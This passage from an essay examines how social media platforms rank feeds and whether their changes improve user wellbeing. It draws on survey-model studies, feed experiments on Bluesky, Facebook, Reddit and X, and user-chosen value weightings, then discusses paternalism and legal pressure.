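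Companies usually choose w by testing how it affects other metrics. Meta counts its survey model as a success largely because more users came back. In a test on over ten million people, low survey ratings fell by 6.84%, high ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta doesn't say what it would have done if ratings and engagement had conflicted. Better ratings are weak evidence that users benefited, since Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of question.

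### Few answers and short tests

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) calls survey answers "sparse and selected". Someone exhausted at midnight may swipe the question away, and weighting the other answers helps only if people like her are among those who reply. Models also predict the answers poorly. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If the relationship is linear, posts with predicted scores one standard deviation above average receive answers that are only 0.2 standard deviations above average.

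The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and most people answer 4 or 5. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with options that run from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Most of these questions concern a single video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats the viewer's immediate experience of the current video as true satisfaction, but someone can enjoy each of forty videos and still regret spending the evening on them. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) covers a longer period, using survey questions designed to predict whether users will return. That is useful to a platform, but people can keep returning to a product they wish did not exist, as many of the students did every day with TikTok.

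Tests can also be too short. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait and other poor material from the feeds of a random group of users, their activity was up about 0.4% after a month but down after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. A company that looked only at the early results would have chosen wrongly both times, even by its own commercial standards.

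Platforms could measure wellbeing directly, but Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, a company would need an experiment with about 12,500 people divided equally between two feeds. It could run one for a major redesign, but it could hardly run one for each of the hundreds of weights in a ranking formula.

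An attempt to help users can also change the algorithm's estimates of what they like. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between one and five in the morning, showed a random group of users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Some users liked celebrity videos more than the algorithm had estimated, so it recommended more of those videos, and the increase outlasted the campaign by weeks.

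### Turning down the loudest accounts

Other researchers have replaced the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and a "diversified" one reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

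The engagement feed had its largest effects, compared with showing the newest posts, on moral outrage and political content, which rose by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

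Bluesky's users lean left, two months is a short time, and enjoying a platform isn't the same as being better off. A larger experiment had less encouraging results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months. Taken together, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties (0.027 SD) but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People used Facebook for 0.37 minutes less a day and X for 0.32 minutes more, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

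Users reported slightly worse experiences overall (0.038 SD). Two of the five feeds caused most of this effect. One added news stories, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may have lost posts they valued. That could explain the contrast with Bluesky, where the researchers changed how prominent different accounts were instead of adding material they thought would be good for users.

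### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

Another approach is to let users set the target. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X. A user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. If she sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the rest to 0, a post rated 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3.

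In a trial with 141 people, researchers ranked posts from each person's own X feed by a value that was important to that person. They showed this feed beside X's ranking, without labels. People picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second trial, 250 people set the weights on values themselves. Those who changed the weight on one value recognised their feed 73% of the time, but those who changed several did so about 62% of the time.

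The feeds people designed ranked posts in an order almost unrelated to X's (a correlation of 0.06). X's ranking therefore barely reflected the values they had asked for, though it didn't systematically work against them either. The trials tested whether people could recognise their feeds, but not whether they liked them or would still want them after a month. People might design an admirable feed and then stop reading it, like the Netflix customer who never watched *Lawrence of Arabia*.

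### The charge of paternalism

Suppose a woman clicks on celebrity gossip every night, and a platform shows her less of it because it thinks she would be better off. She could object that this is paternalistic, since the platform knows little about the rest of her life and may underestimate how much she needs an hour of gossip after a hard day.

The charge of paternalism doesn't apply to every platform that moves away from clicks. If she gives the gossip one star, a platform that shows her less of it is following her stated preference instead of her revealed one, as did the hypothetical Twitter feed that Milli and colleagues built. Demoting a post to protect other people isn't paternalistic either. The objection is strongest when a platform overrides both what she does and what she says, for her own good. YouTube comes close to this when it declines to recommend flat-earth videos even to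 viewers who say they are very satisfied with them, although it also cites its responsibility to society.

One reply is to give users controls, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of people use them, apart from choosing whom to follow, so the default matters. Internal Meta documents showed that 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. About a third of users, then, kept whichever setting the company chose. The other 65% apparently switched the counts back on, which suggests that a default can be easy to change and that most people didn't want the counts hidden.

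Another reply is that platforms have no neutral ranking to fall back on. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that X's feed gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty, possibly without anyone having chosen those values. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours people who post most often. The researchers behind the Bluesky feed say in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that they made no top-down decision about content and only made the feed more representative. But they still chose a target when they decided that the feed should represent everyone, not just the people who post most.

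This reply shows that a platform must choose some target, but it doesn't show that any target is acceptable. The woman has less to complain about if the platform tells her what it is maximising and lets her change the target with one tap than if it quietly decides that gossip is bad for her or quietly exploits her weakness for it.

### Pressure from courts and age limits

Companies also face outside pressure. A jury returned a verdict against Meta and Google in 2026, and Meta's figures on hidden like counts became public through a case brought by Massachusetts. The risk of damages gives a company a reason to care about harms that don't reduce engagement, but mainly those that somebody could prove in court. A user couldn't prove harm from an evening wasted on dull videos. Age limits such as Australia's put less pressure on how platforms rank posts, because even if every teenager obeyed, a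 platform could keep ranking posts for adults as before.
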